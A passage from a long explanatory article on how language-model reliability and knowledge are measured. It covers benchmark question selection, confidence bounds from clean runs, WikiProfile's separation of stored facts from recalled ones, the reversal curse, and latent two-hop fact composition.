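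This suggests that the best models have the necessary abilities but sometimes fail to use them, though a model can get some of the counting questions right by luck. For example, a model that can only estimate that there are about four steaming mugs will sometimes output four.

People also make mistakes on these questions. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each question right would complete only 21% of the families. Human errors may well be less evenly spread, and a rater who gets a question wrong once might get it right every time afterward. Still, the single-attempt average is not evidence that an ordinary person would score 100% on the strict measure.

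### Mostly a test of seeing

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks these errors down: 31% of all wrong answers involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. One of the public questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model has to find the words, pick out the right letter in each and see its colour, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

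Much of the 73% reflects the benchmark's heavy use of images, since 58% of the prompts contain one. But images are also harder for these models. If all the other errors came from text-only prompts, the error rate on prompts with images would be about twice the rate on text-only prompts. The ratio would be higher if some of the other errors, such as faulty logic, also occurred on prompts with images.

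Kelly and colleagues also found that extra thinking improved results on images far less than on text and symbols, probably because the model reasons from what it has already taken from the picture. If it has merged two mugs into one, longer reasoning still starts from the wrong count.

This limits what the headline score can show about reasoning. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may still be able to count. As a control, the tester could describe the same mugs in a sentence and ask how many have no steam. If the model gets that right every time, its errors on the photograph come from its vision.

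### Questions chosen because models failed them

Because a panel model had to fail each seed, the benchmark's failure rates, like those of other stress tests, don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Suppose a panel of models gets 200 of 10,000 elementary questions wrong, and a researcher keeps only those 200. A newer model then fails 20 of the 200 and would have passed all the others. It scores 90% on the 200, but it would have scored 99.8% on the full set. Astra's 92.4% therefore doesn't mean that it gets 7.6% of everyday questions wrong, or even 7.6% of easy ones.

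The filter can let easy questions through, however. Five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to make a mistake, and one mistake is enough. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of failing, a question would get through 18% of the time. Some seeds may therefore be in the benchmark because of one unlucky run by the smallest model, and stronger models will find them easy. This helps to explain how models can score 97% on questions that the researchers selected because models had failed them.

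The way questions were selected can also affect comparisons between companies. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The benchmark could include a question that only Claude models get wrong, but not one that only some other company's models get wrong. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the questions will be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took first and second place on single attempts. This effect may be tiny, but the published scores aren't enough to rule it out. A benchmark built this way can also miss a weakness that is new in the latest models, because the older panel would have answered the relevant questions correctly and the researchers would have discarded them.

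Humanity's Last Exam, the expert-level benchmark whose name Google DeepMind is playing on, used a stronger form of the same filter. Its organizers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This selection partly explains the low first scores. The University of Sydney (2026) notes that it is why the first results differed so much from those on other tests, where chatbots were scoring above 90%.

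Google DeepMind is running a public competition until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas reports that the winning entries should help shape later versions of the benchmark. Continuing to select questions this way will keep the benchmark difficult, but a lower score on a later version won't necessarily mean that models have got worse. To limit leakage, the company has published only 112 of the 544 prompts.

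### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a model answers n independent trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate might be zero, or it might be small enough that the tester was lucky. If the failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

For small f, the solution is about f = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% describes the method, in that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, all n trials would be clean less than one time in twenty.

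Under the 3/n rule, a hundred trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and it takes 300 to lower that limit to 1%. The rule is too pessimistic for very short runs, so the equation should be solved exactly for those. Four right answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 53%, and sixteen with 17%. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. When a task has many steps and errors add up, even a failure rate of 1% per step can be too high.

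Independence is the condition that testers most easily break. If Model B answered one of its good questions 300 times without a mistake, its failure rate on that question would be put below 1%, but its failure rate across all questions would still be 10%. To measure the overall rate, the tester has to draw different questions at random from the kind the model will face in use. Asking 30 of them once each would catch at least one failure by Model B about 96% of the time. For the same reason, 16 correct answers out of 16 on one family in Humanity's First Exam aren't 16 independent trials of a skill, because they come from four closely related prompts.

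Testing takes an impractical number of trials when failures have to be very rare. Engineers say a system has "five nines" if it works 99.999% of the time, which allows one failure in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim would take 300,000 trials without a failure. Kim and colleagues call the number of runs needed for rare failures prohibitive. They reduced it by using the systematic failures they had found to sample more heavily from cases where a model was likely to fail, which took up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. This method requires a correction for how rarely those cases come up in ordinary use. Without it, the estimate will have the same bias as a benchmark made of questions that models have already failed.

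## Retrieving a single fact, forwards and in reverse

Asking a model the same question many times shows how often it gets the answer wrong, but not why. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. A developer can supply a missing fact only by training the model on more text or building a larger model, whereas a better question or some time to think may be enough for the model to retrieve a fact it has already learned.

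Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a benchmark called WikiProfile to tell these cases apart. Each question is about a single fact, so a model can't go wrong by combining facts badly. The benchmark needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are secret.

### How WikiProfile tests a fact

The test compares how well a model recalls a fact when given the start of a Wikipedia article that contains it and when asked a plain question. Language models train on a great deal of Wikipedia, so a model that has stored the fact should be most likely to produce it when given the start of the article. If it succeeds there but fails on the plain question, it has stored the fact but can't retrieve it from the question.

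WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts. Each one connects a subject, which the Wikipedia article mentions first, with an object, which comes later. There are ten tasks for each fact:

- **Two encoding tasks.** In the completion task, the model sees the article up to the point just before the object and has to continue it. The contextual task shows the same text but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question.
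- **Four closed-book questions.** Two direct questions ask for the object and two reverse questions ask for the subject. One question of each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other sounds more like something a person would type.
- **Four multiple-choice questions.** These are the closed-book questions with four possible answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and searched the web for other possible answers. If any question about a fact was ambiguous, the researchers dropped the fact. They then read 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them.

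Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. A second model marked the answers, leaving out any that were too vague to judge. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for the question is

g = c / (c + i)

and the model passes if g is above 0.5. The two main definitions follow from these passes. A model has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four closed-book questions. The researchers always measure encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks first might work out the answer from other facts.

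### One fact through the definitions

Take an invented article: "Skerrin Lighthouse stands on a reef off the west coast of Scotland. It first shone in 1871. Its architect was Una Marwick." The lighthouse is the subject and Marwick is the object. A model without thinking might get these results:

| Task | Right | Wrong | Too vague | Grade | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article after "Its architect was" | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.43 | No |
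| Read the article, then say who the architect was | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Who was the architect of Skerrin Lighthouse? | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Who designed Skerrin Lighthouse? | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Una Marwick was the architect of which lighthouse? | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| Which lighthouse did Una Marwick design? | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | Yes |

The model passed the second task, so it has encoded the fact. Passing one task is enough, since Marwick's name does not appear in the text given to the model, and a model could hardly produce such an unusual name seven times out of eight without having stored it. Failing the first task proves little, because chatbots have learned to answer questions and may complete an unfinished sentence with "a local engineer", which is reasonable but doesn't contain the fact.

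By this definition, however, the model does not know the fact. Of its 31 gradable closed-book responses, 23 (74%) were correct, but one reverse question scored exactly 0.5, and passing requires a higher score. The definition is strict because a person who knows who designed the lighthouse can answer all four questions. If a model passes only some of them, whether it answers correctly depends on how the user asks.

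Now let the model think. If its score on the failed question rises to seven out of eight and it still passes the other three, it knows the fact only with thinking. That is one of WikiProfile's five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts that three of the tested models had in each:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
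|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

A model could know a fact without thinking but fail both encoding tasks. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts, and the researchers attributed it to chance or marking errors.

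### What models store and what they can reach

The strongest of the 13 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but Calderon and colleagues report that these same models could not recall 25–33% of the facts without thinking. The table lists 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. These models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

Larger models mostly store more facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Recall failures rose from 13% to 32% over the same range, because a model can only fail to recall what it has stored. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro could not produce even with thinking, 87% were recall failures.

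In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts it had not encoded. Thinking may help even though questions about a single fact don't seem to need reasoning, because the model writes down related details, such as where a lighthouse stands and when it opened, and so rebuilds some of the context in which it first read the fact.

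In models trained to think, thinking raised both consistency and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This suggests that thinking didn't help only by making the answers more varied, which could raise pass@k by luck but wouldn't make a model more consistent. In the larger Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, thinking raised pass@k but lowered consistency, so telling a model to think doesn't necessarily give the same benefit as training it to.

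### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four others. This difference alone can create a gap between the two measures. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six questions. It would count as encoding 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts, but as knowing only 0.9⁴, or 66%. About a third of the facts would then look "stored but out of reach", even though the article's text had made no difference.

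The rule can also exaggerate differences between kinds of fact. If the chance of passing drops to 80% for rare facts, encoding falls only from 99% to 96%, but knowing falls from 66% to 41%. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are stored but hard to recall. That may be true, but the gap would be larger in recall than in encoding even if rare facts were just slightly harder on every task.

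Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so this arithmetic overstates the effect. The researchers also tried other thresholds, and the best models still encoded nearly all the facts when the grade had to exceed 0.99. This is good evidence that the original context helps, but the exact size of the recall problem is less certain. A fairer measure would compare the contextual question with the direct question it came from, since the two have the same answer and nearly the same wording, and differ mainly in the passage that precedes the contextual one.

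The higher recovery rate for encoded facts should be interpreted with similar caution. Some of those facts were near misses, like the one in the lighthouse question, which had four right answers out of eight, so a small improvement is enough for them to pass. Facts that failed both encoding tasks are likely to be further from passing.

### Giving the model the first piece of the answer

Another way to test whether a model has stored a fact is to give it a hint. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish it. They compare this to helping someone remember a word by telling them how it begins. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

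A hint also supplies information, so someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris without knowing anything about the Games. To check for this, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. The model had considered both tokens about equally likely beforehand. If the hint only helped with guessing, the model should have been equally confident in finishing either answer.

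The four models tested this way were more confident after the correct token on 60–67% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance. So the models did have some knowledge of the answers, though not necessarily for most questions. If a model recognizes the right start on some questions and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 65% means it recognizes about 30% of them.

The researchers also found that written reasoning corrected many of the same errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They take this as a sign that the model had encoded the answers. Their standard is looser than WikiProfile's, which doesn't count answers that require thinking as encoded, and a model given 16 attempts has many chances to be right by luck.

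### The reversal curse

The scoring problem doesn't affect WikiProfile's comparison of direct and reverse questions, because a model has to pass two questions in each direction. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions.

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often failed when a question gave B and asked for A, a weakness they named the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often reverse a fact in the prompt, even when they can't reverse the same fact from memory.

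Autoregressive training makes the failure unsurprising. A model trained on "The architect of Skerrin Lighthouse was Una Marwick" learns to predict Marwick after the lighthouse, but that sentence doesn't train it to predict the lighthouse after Marwick. If A is the lighthouse and B is Marwick, training raises P(B | A), while the reverse question depends on P(A | B). Bayes' rule connects these probabilities, but a network doesn't apply the rule to its own predictions, so one can rise while the other stays the same.

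GPT-5's 74% is far from total failure, probably because its training data included many of the facts in both orders. WikiProfile takes each fact's order from a single article, but another page might list Marwick's works, and a model trained on that page would have learned the "reverse" direction in the usual way.

### Understanding the relation or remembering the order

Another possible explanation is that the model never learned how "father" and "son" are related. It would then fail to get from "A is the father of B" to "B is the son of A" even if order made no difference. Experiments on commercial models can't easily separate these explanations, because nobody outside the company knows which sentences the model was trained on.

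In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on invented families. Each name had three parts, each chosen from a pool of 100, which allowed a million names. For the training families, the text stated each relationship in both directions, so the models could learn that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. For 500 test families, it stated only one direction. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions, using only the training families.

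If the text about a test family includes "A is the father of B", these questions separate the relation from the order:

| Question | Answer | Relation word | Order of the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | Same as in the text | Same as in the text |
| Who is the son of A? | B | Opposite | Same as in the text |
| Who is the father of B? | A | Same as in the text | Reversed |
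| B is the son of whom? | A | Opposite | Reversed |

With suitable training, models given text saying that A is the father of B correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", which suggests that they understood the relation. They did far worse whenever the names were in reverse order, even on "Who is the father of B?", which uses the same relation word as the text.

Symmetric relations are a useful control because the models don't have to learn a second word for the reverse direction. If A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A. Yet reversing the names caused the same kind of drop. The models also learned people's jobs from sentences in both orders, such as "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A". Their accuracy on these facts was almost the same in both directions, so the drop was not due to a general inability to answer backwards questions.

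The results are strong evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that the models understood "father" and "son", because a model that had only linked A's name to B's could answer "Who is the son of A?" without understanding the word "son". The researchers tested understanding separately by putting facts about new people in the prompt. Models trained on 2,000 families almost always failed to complete the opposite relation for these new people, even though they did well on the families they had memorized. Models trained on 10,000 families completed it correctly at least 95% of the time.

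Memory could even worsen as understanding improved. When the researchers increased the training data to 200,000 families without enlarging the model, the model applied the relations to new people but could no longer recall most of the individual test families, and its accuracy on implied facts about them fell below 5%. A tester who saw only that score might conclude that the model had never learned what "son" means.

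Another experiment makes it even harder to attribute the failure to a missing relation. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used 20,000 artificial facts covering 1,000 entities and 20 relations. A model read all but 200 of the facts in both directions, so it saw thousands of examples of how each kind of fact reversed. After ordinary next-token training, it still got almost none of the 200 facts it had read only forwards right when tested in reverse.

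### Training a model to fill in blanks

If order is the cause, a model that doesn't learn from left to right should have less trouble. Masked diffusion models are a good test. They learn by predicting randomly hidden tokens in a text from the visible tokens on both sides. To write an answer, they start with blanks and gradually fill them in.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a diffusion model recalled family relationships about equally well in both directions, scoring about four percentage points higher on reverse questions. Their diffusion training was still immature, so they conclude only that the gap was small.

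The usual explanation is that filling in blanks lets the model practise both directions. If the text is "A is B" and A is hidden, the model has to predict A from B. But Jeon and colleagues point out that this does not fully explain success on "B is ___", because the model practised predicting A with B after the blank, not before it.

They explain the transfer with a model that has a single layer. For each pair of tokens, it has a number Y(A, B) that measures how strongly seeing B supports the answer A. Another number, the attention weight α, controls how much the model uses each visible token. The score for answer A is

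score(A) = Σ α(x) · Y(A, x)

where the sum runs over the tokens x that the model can see. With suitable ways of representing position, moving B to the other side of the blank changes α but not Y. Practice on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the model can use this when it later sees "B is ___". An autoregressive model that reads "A is B" raises Y(B, A) instead, which is no help in getting from B to A.

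To test this, the researchers trained one-layer diffusion and autoregressive models on sequences in which a lowercase letter came before its capital, such as d before D, with zeros in the other positions. They never showed the letters in the opposite order. Both models learned the forward task almost perfectly. When the capital came first, the diffusion models predicted the lowercase letter correctly 34–56% of the time, depending on sequence length, and the autoregressive models never did.

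Reverse accuracy depended heavily on how the model represented position. On sequences of ten tokens, it was 11.5% with a method that mixes a token's position into the information it passes on. It was 43.1% with RoPE, a common method that uses position only to direct attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, a simpler method of the same kind. These results match the theory and show that being able to see the tokens on both sides does not by itself solve the problem.

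Full-sized diffusion models have the same limitation. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced how two such models look up facts and found that the lookup depends on both the wording of the question and its direction. When they edited facts in the models' parameters from both directions, accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in the other. The need to edit both directions suggests that these models don't store a fact in a single form that works in any direction.

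Autoregressive models can also learn from text with blanks. In one method that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested, the training text states a fact with a blank and then in full, such as "___ is B. A is B." The model therefore sees B before it has to predict A. On facts about fictional celebrities, this raised the reverse accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from almost zero to 45%. BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%.

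The researchers then repeated the training, hiding other words but never A. Reverse accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of training on every dataset where they tried it. BERT could still see the whole sentence, but to answer in reverse it also needed practice in producing A.

### The identity bridge

The obvious remedy is to add each fact to the training data in reverse. This works, but someone has to find and rewrite the facts, and the unusual sentences may affect the model's writing. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried an easier remedy, adding only trivially true statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

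It seems odd that such a statement could help, and the explanation depends on how training chooses between solutions. Consider a simplified model that has learned that Alice's husband is Bob. Its parameters form a table in which each number measures how strongly a name in the question supports a name as the answer:

| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is Alice** | 1 | x |
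| **Answer is Bob** | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact requires the 1 in the bottom left. The identity statements require the other two 1s, because they link each name to itself. The model has no training example for x, the link from Bob back to Alice.

Many values of x fit the training data equally well, but under the conditions the researchers analyse, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the table's rows resemble one another. Here the norm is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so training fills in the reverse link. Without the identity statements, the table with the smallest norm has a 1 for the forward fact and zeros everywhere else, so x stays at 0. The researchers prove a more general version of this result for a one-layer model.

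The plain version failed on a real language model, Llama 3.2 1B. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help it to reverse anything. The version that worked used these questions about each of 100 randomly matched couples, with the first repeated six times:

- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

After this training, the model correctly answered about half of test questions such as "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. It had learned to give the same name for "Alice's husband" and for "Bob", so it could apply what it had learned about the wife of "Alice's husband" to the wife of "Bob".

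The result is fragile. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when the researchers replaced the names with numbers of one token each, but it fell to 10% for names of three tokens. It also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps the parameters small, and was 55% at the best value but 12% at half that value. Training on the second question, where the answer is a name the model has just seen, also made the model sometimes repeat a name by mistake, replying that the wife of Bob is Bob.

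Even so, the recipe rules out the strictest version of the order explanation, that a model must see every fact in reverse, because the model was never trained on "Bob's wife is Alice". It did have to be trained to give "Alice" as an answer to a question about a wife, which fits the finding that reversal fails when a model never has to predict A.

Together, the experiments suggest that order is the main cause. Models reverse facts poorly even when the relation has no opposite to learn, and even after seeing thousands of other facts reversed. Understanding the relation is still necessary, as the failures on new families showed, but it isn't enough.

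### Whether an unreachable fact counts as stored

Calderon and colleagues go further and classify the reversal curse as a failure of recall. Their evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. They argue that if a model can recognize the right answer to a reverse question, it must have stored the association in both directions.

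That doesn't follow, because the choices change the task. If a model is asked which lighthouse Una Marwick designed and Skerrin Lighthouse is an option, it can start from Skerrin and recall its architect, which requires only the forward link. Some options may also be easy to eliminate. For example, one question in the benchmark asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and lists Friends Again among the four choices.

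Thinking may help in a similar way. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two. A model that can write before answering could list several Scottish lighthouses and check the architect of each. This would turn the reverse question into a series of forward ones, so the model would not need a stored link from Marwick to the lighthouse.

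Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a shared link inside models that had learned to reverse facts. They found that the internal activity for a fact was far apart from the activity for its reverse, and a simple statistical test showed no consistent step from one to the other. Their results suggest that the models had stored each direction as a separate entry, although the test could have missed a more complicated connection.

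If that is also true of commercial models, a model can have a fact stored under "Skerrin" but not under "Marwick". WikiProfile would count the fact as encoded, because both encoding tasks show the model the article up to the object and require it to produce the object. The researchers made no reverse version of these tasks, since the article usually contains the answer to the reverse question, often in its title. "Encoded" therefore means that the model can produce the fact in the direction Wikipedia states it. A model that fails the reverse question might have the fact stored in that direction but be unable to retrieve it, or it might not have it stored in that direction at all.

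The definition can also give wrong results in the forward direction. A model may pass an encoding task by guessing from the surrounding text, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. It may also fail on a fact it has learned, because it learned the fact from a different article and needs that article's wording to recall it. Wikipedia's facts are relatively prominent, so a model that has encoded 98% of them may have encoded much less of a specialist journal or a company's manuals.

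## Combining two known facts without written steps

A model that can recall two facts separately may still fail to combine them. Suppose a tester asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that can reason in writing first will write "86" and then find the element. Without written steps, it has to work out the age and use it to find the element internally before it writes anything.

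The age is the question's bridge entity, the unstated middle item that links the two facts. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used the term in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) for prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. Researchers often call each step a "hop" and a question with two steps a two-hop question.

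Joining two facts is about the smallest piece of reasoning there is, so researchers use these questions to test how much a model can do without writing anything down. The results matter to people who oversee models by reading their written reasoning.

### Building a fair test

A wrong answer to the Tesla question has several possible causes, and a tester needs control problems to separate them:

| Question | Thinking allowed? | What a failure suggests |
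|---|---|---|
| At what age did Tesla die? | No | The model can't recall the first fact |
| Which element has atomic number 86? | No | The model can't recall the second fact |
| The full question | Yes | The model misreads the question |
| The full question | No | If it passes the other three, it can't combine the facts without writing |

The second control has to test whether the model can name the element from its atomic number, because a model that can give radon's atomic number may still fail at the reverse.

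A model's scores on the single facts also limit its score on the full questions. If it recalls each fact 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will have both facts for only 81% of the questions, so a score of 81% would mean that it combines facts perfectly. Testers often correct for this by counting only the questions for which the model knows both facts.

A model can also answer correctly without combining the two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, give the example of asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The performer is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono, but many articles mention the song and Ono together, so a model could connect them without identifying Lennon. Sometimes the first step is trivial, because a phrase like "the first president of the United States" is practically another name for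 George Washington.

One remedy is to exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in the training data. When researchers did this, the best models of the time could combine the facts in 80% of questions where the bridge was a country, but in only 5% where it was a year. A test that used only countries would have greatly overstated the models' general ability to combine facts. Another remedy is to pair facts that nobody would normally mention together, as the Tesla question does, but the safest is to invent the facts.

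The tester also has to make sure the model isn't writing any steps. Telling it to reply with one word isn't enough, since many models write their reasoning in a separate channel that the user doesn't see. Some companies report how many thinking tokens a model used, and a valid trial should show zero.

### Facts about people who don't exist

Balesni and colleagues trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about fictional couples. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born. They made 693 such chains and trained the models on both facts in every chain, keeping the two facts in separate documents. For 450 chains, they also trained the models on the two-step question, to show them what sort of answer to give. They used the other 243 for testing.

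The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they scored no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question's answer.

One possible reason is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. A transformer passes text through a fixed sequence of layers, and it seems to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring ones. If Russ's marriage is in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace is in layer 10, the model will find Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the first facts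 into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. So did a version they trained to represent the bridge partway through the network.

The models did combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language, even though it had learned the two facts separately.

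This last result disproves the claim that language models can't combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps. It also shows that tests with invented facts can underestimate a model's ability. Invented facts remove the shortcuts that can make a model look too good on real facts, but the model learns them in a short burst of extra training, unlike the way it learned about Python.

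### Why the second fact is harder to use

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on a set of invented facts and on two-step questions that used only some of those facts, then tested it on new combinations. The model eventually did well if the second fact had already served as the second step of some training question, even when the first fact had never been part of one. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed however long training continued.

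Their explanation is that the upper layers do little when the model learns a single fact. When it learns where Hay was born, the lower layers find the city and the upper layers pass it on to the output. In the question about Russ's spouse, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace. They haven't been trained to do this unless the fact has already appeared as a second step.

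This could explain the difference between Hay and Python. The test facts about birthplaces had never been used as the second step, whereas ordinary text must refer to Python and its creator in many indirect ways. If so, models should do worse when the real fact comes first and the invented one second.

It also suggests why writing out the steps helps. Once "Hay" is part of the text, the model processes it from the first layer up, as it did when it learned Hay's birthplace. Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect inside the network with a looped transformer, in which the upper four layers are identical to the lower four, so the model runs the same layers twice. The second lookup can then use the layers that learned the fact, and the looped model succeeded on all four kinds of test question.

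Looping alone isn't always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), neither an ordinary eight-layer model nor a plain looped one ever answered more than 1.2% of questions whose bridge had never been a bridge in training. The models saw only two to four two-step sentences for each single fact, and Zhang and Chen say a looped model can succeed if it sees many more.

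Zhang and Chen mainly wanted to compare training a model to predict only the final answer, as earlier experiments often did, with training it to predict every token, as real language models do. They first needed a model that could do the task at all, so they designed a family of looped models called Baton. Between the two passes, a Baton model puts its guess at the bridge into a separate slot, in the same form as a word in the input, which is close to writing the word down but isn't readable by people.

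The steadiest Baton design ended with 96–100% accuracy when the model learned only from the answers. When the model learned from every token, accuracy peaked at 50–98%, depending on the run, then declined to 14–86%. The decline came from the second step, as the model could still recall both facts.

A simpler Baton design shows one way that ordinary training can interfere with combining facts. In the sentence "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing", the model should work out that the spouse is Hay after reading "Russ's spouse's", but next-token training makes it predict "birthplace" at that same point. This design scored zero when it learned from every token. When the researchers stopped training it on that prediction, its accuracy peaked at 81–98% but later fell to 13% or less.

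These models have only a few million parameters and are trained only on a list of made-up facts. The experiments identify obstacles that may also affect larger models, but they can't show how large those obstacles are for a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

### More steps need much more practice

Models can also learn to combine more than two facts, but they need many more training examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". After training on 20,000 two-step questions, a model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. It needed 200,000 examples to get above 90% on three-step questions, and two million to master four-step ones.

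Longer chains need more training examples because each added step multiplies the number of possible combinations. Twenty relations give 400 possible pairs, 8,000 sequences of three and 160,000 sequences of four. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples, so the main difficulty was the number of combinations rather than the length of the chain. Starting with easier questions also reduced the number of examples needed, but longer chains still needed many more.

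The tests used a few fixed amounts of data, so the tenfold increase per step is approximate. The models also needed more layers for longer chains, because they looked up the bridges one after another as the text passed through the network.

### When both facts are in the prompt

All of these small models had to retrieve the facts from their parameters. When the facts to be combined are in the prompt instead, poor recall can't explain a failure. For example, a contract may state the rent for one flat and then say that a second flat costs the same.

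Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on at least a trillion tokens of web text. Each prompt listed three people's birth years, then matched three more people to them by birth year. For example, if Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to give Bob's birth year.

When a prompt stated the year directly, all the models in the main comparison were right at least 99% of the time. On the two-step version, where guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, almost all of them scored within five percentage points of chance. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is the score a model would get by solving a quarter of the questions and guessing on the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

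This result differs from that of Balesni and colleagues, whose models could combine invented facts in a prompt, but those models had further training in answering questions. Allen-Zhu tested base models, which have learned only to continue text. The base models were also trained on less text, and one matched Llama 3.1 8B on standard benchmarks after training on about a fifteenth as much. So a model with 8 billion parameters may learn the skill with more or better-chosen training, and that size is not a threshold at which the skill appears. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-step examples early in training.

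### What the largest models can do

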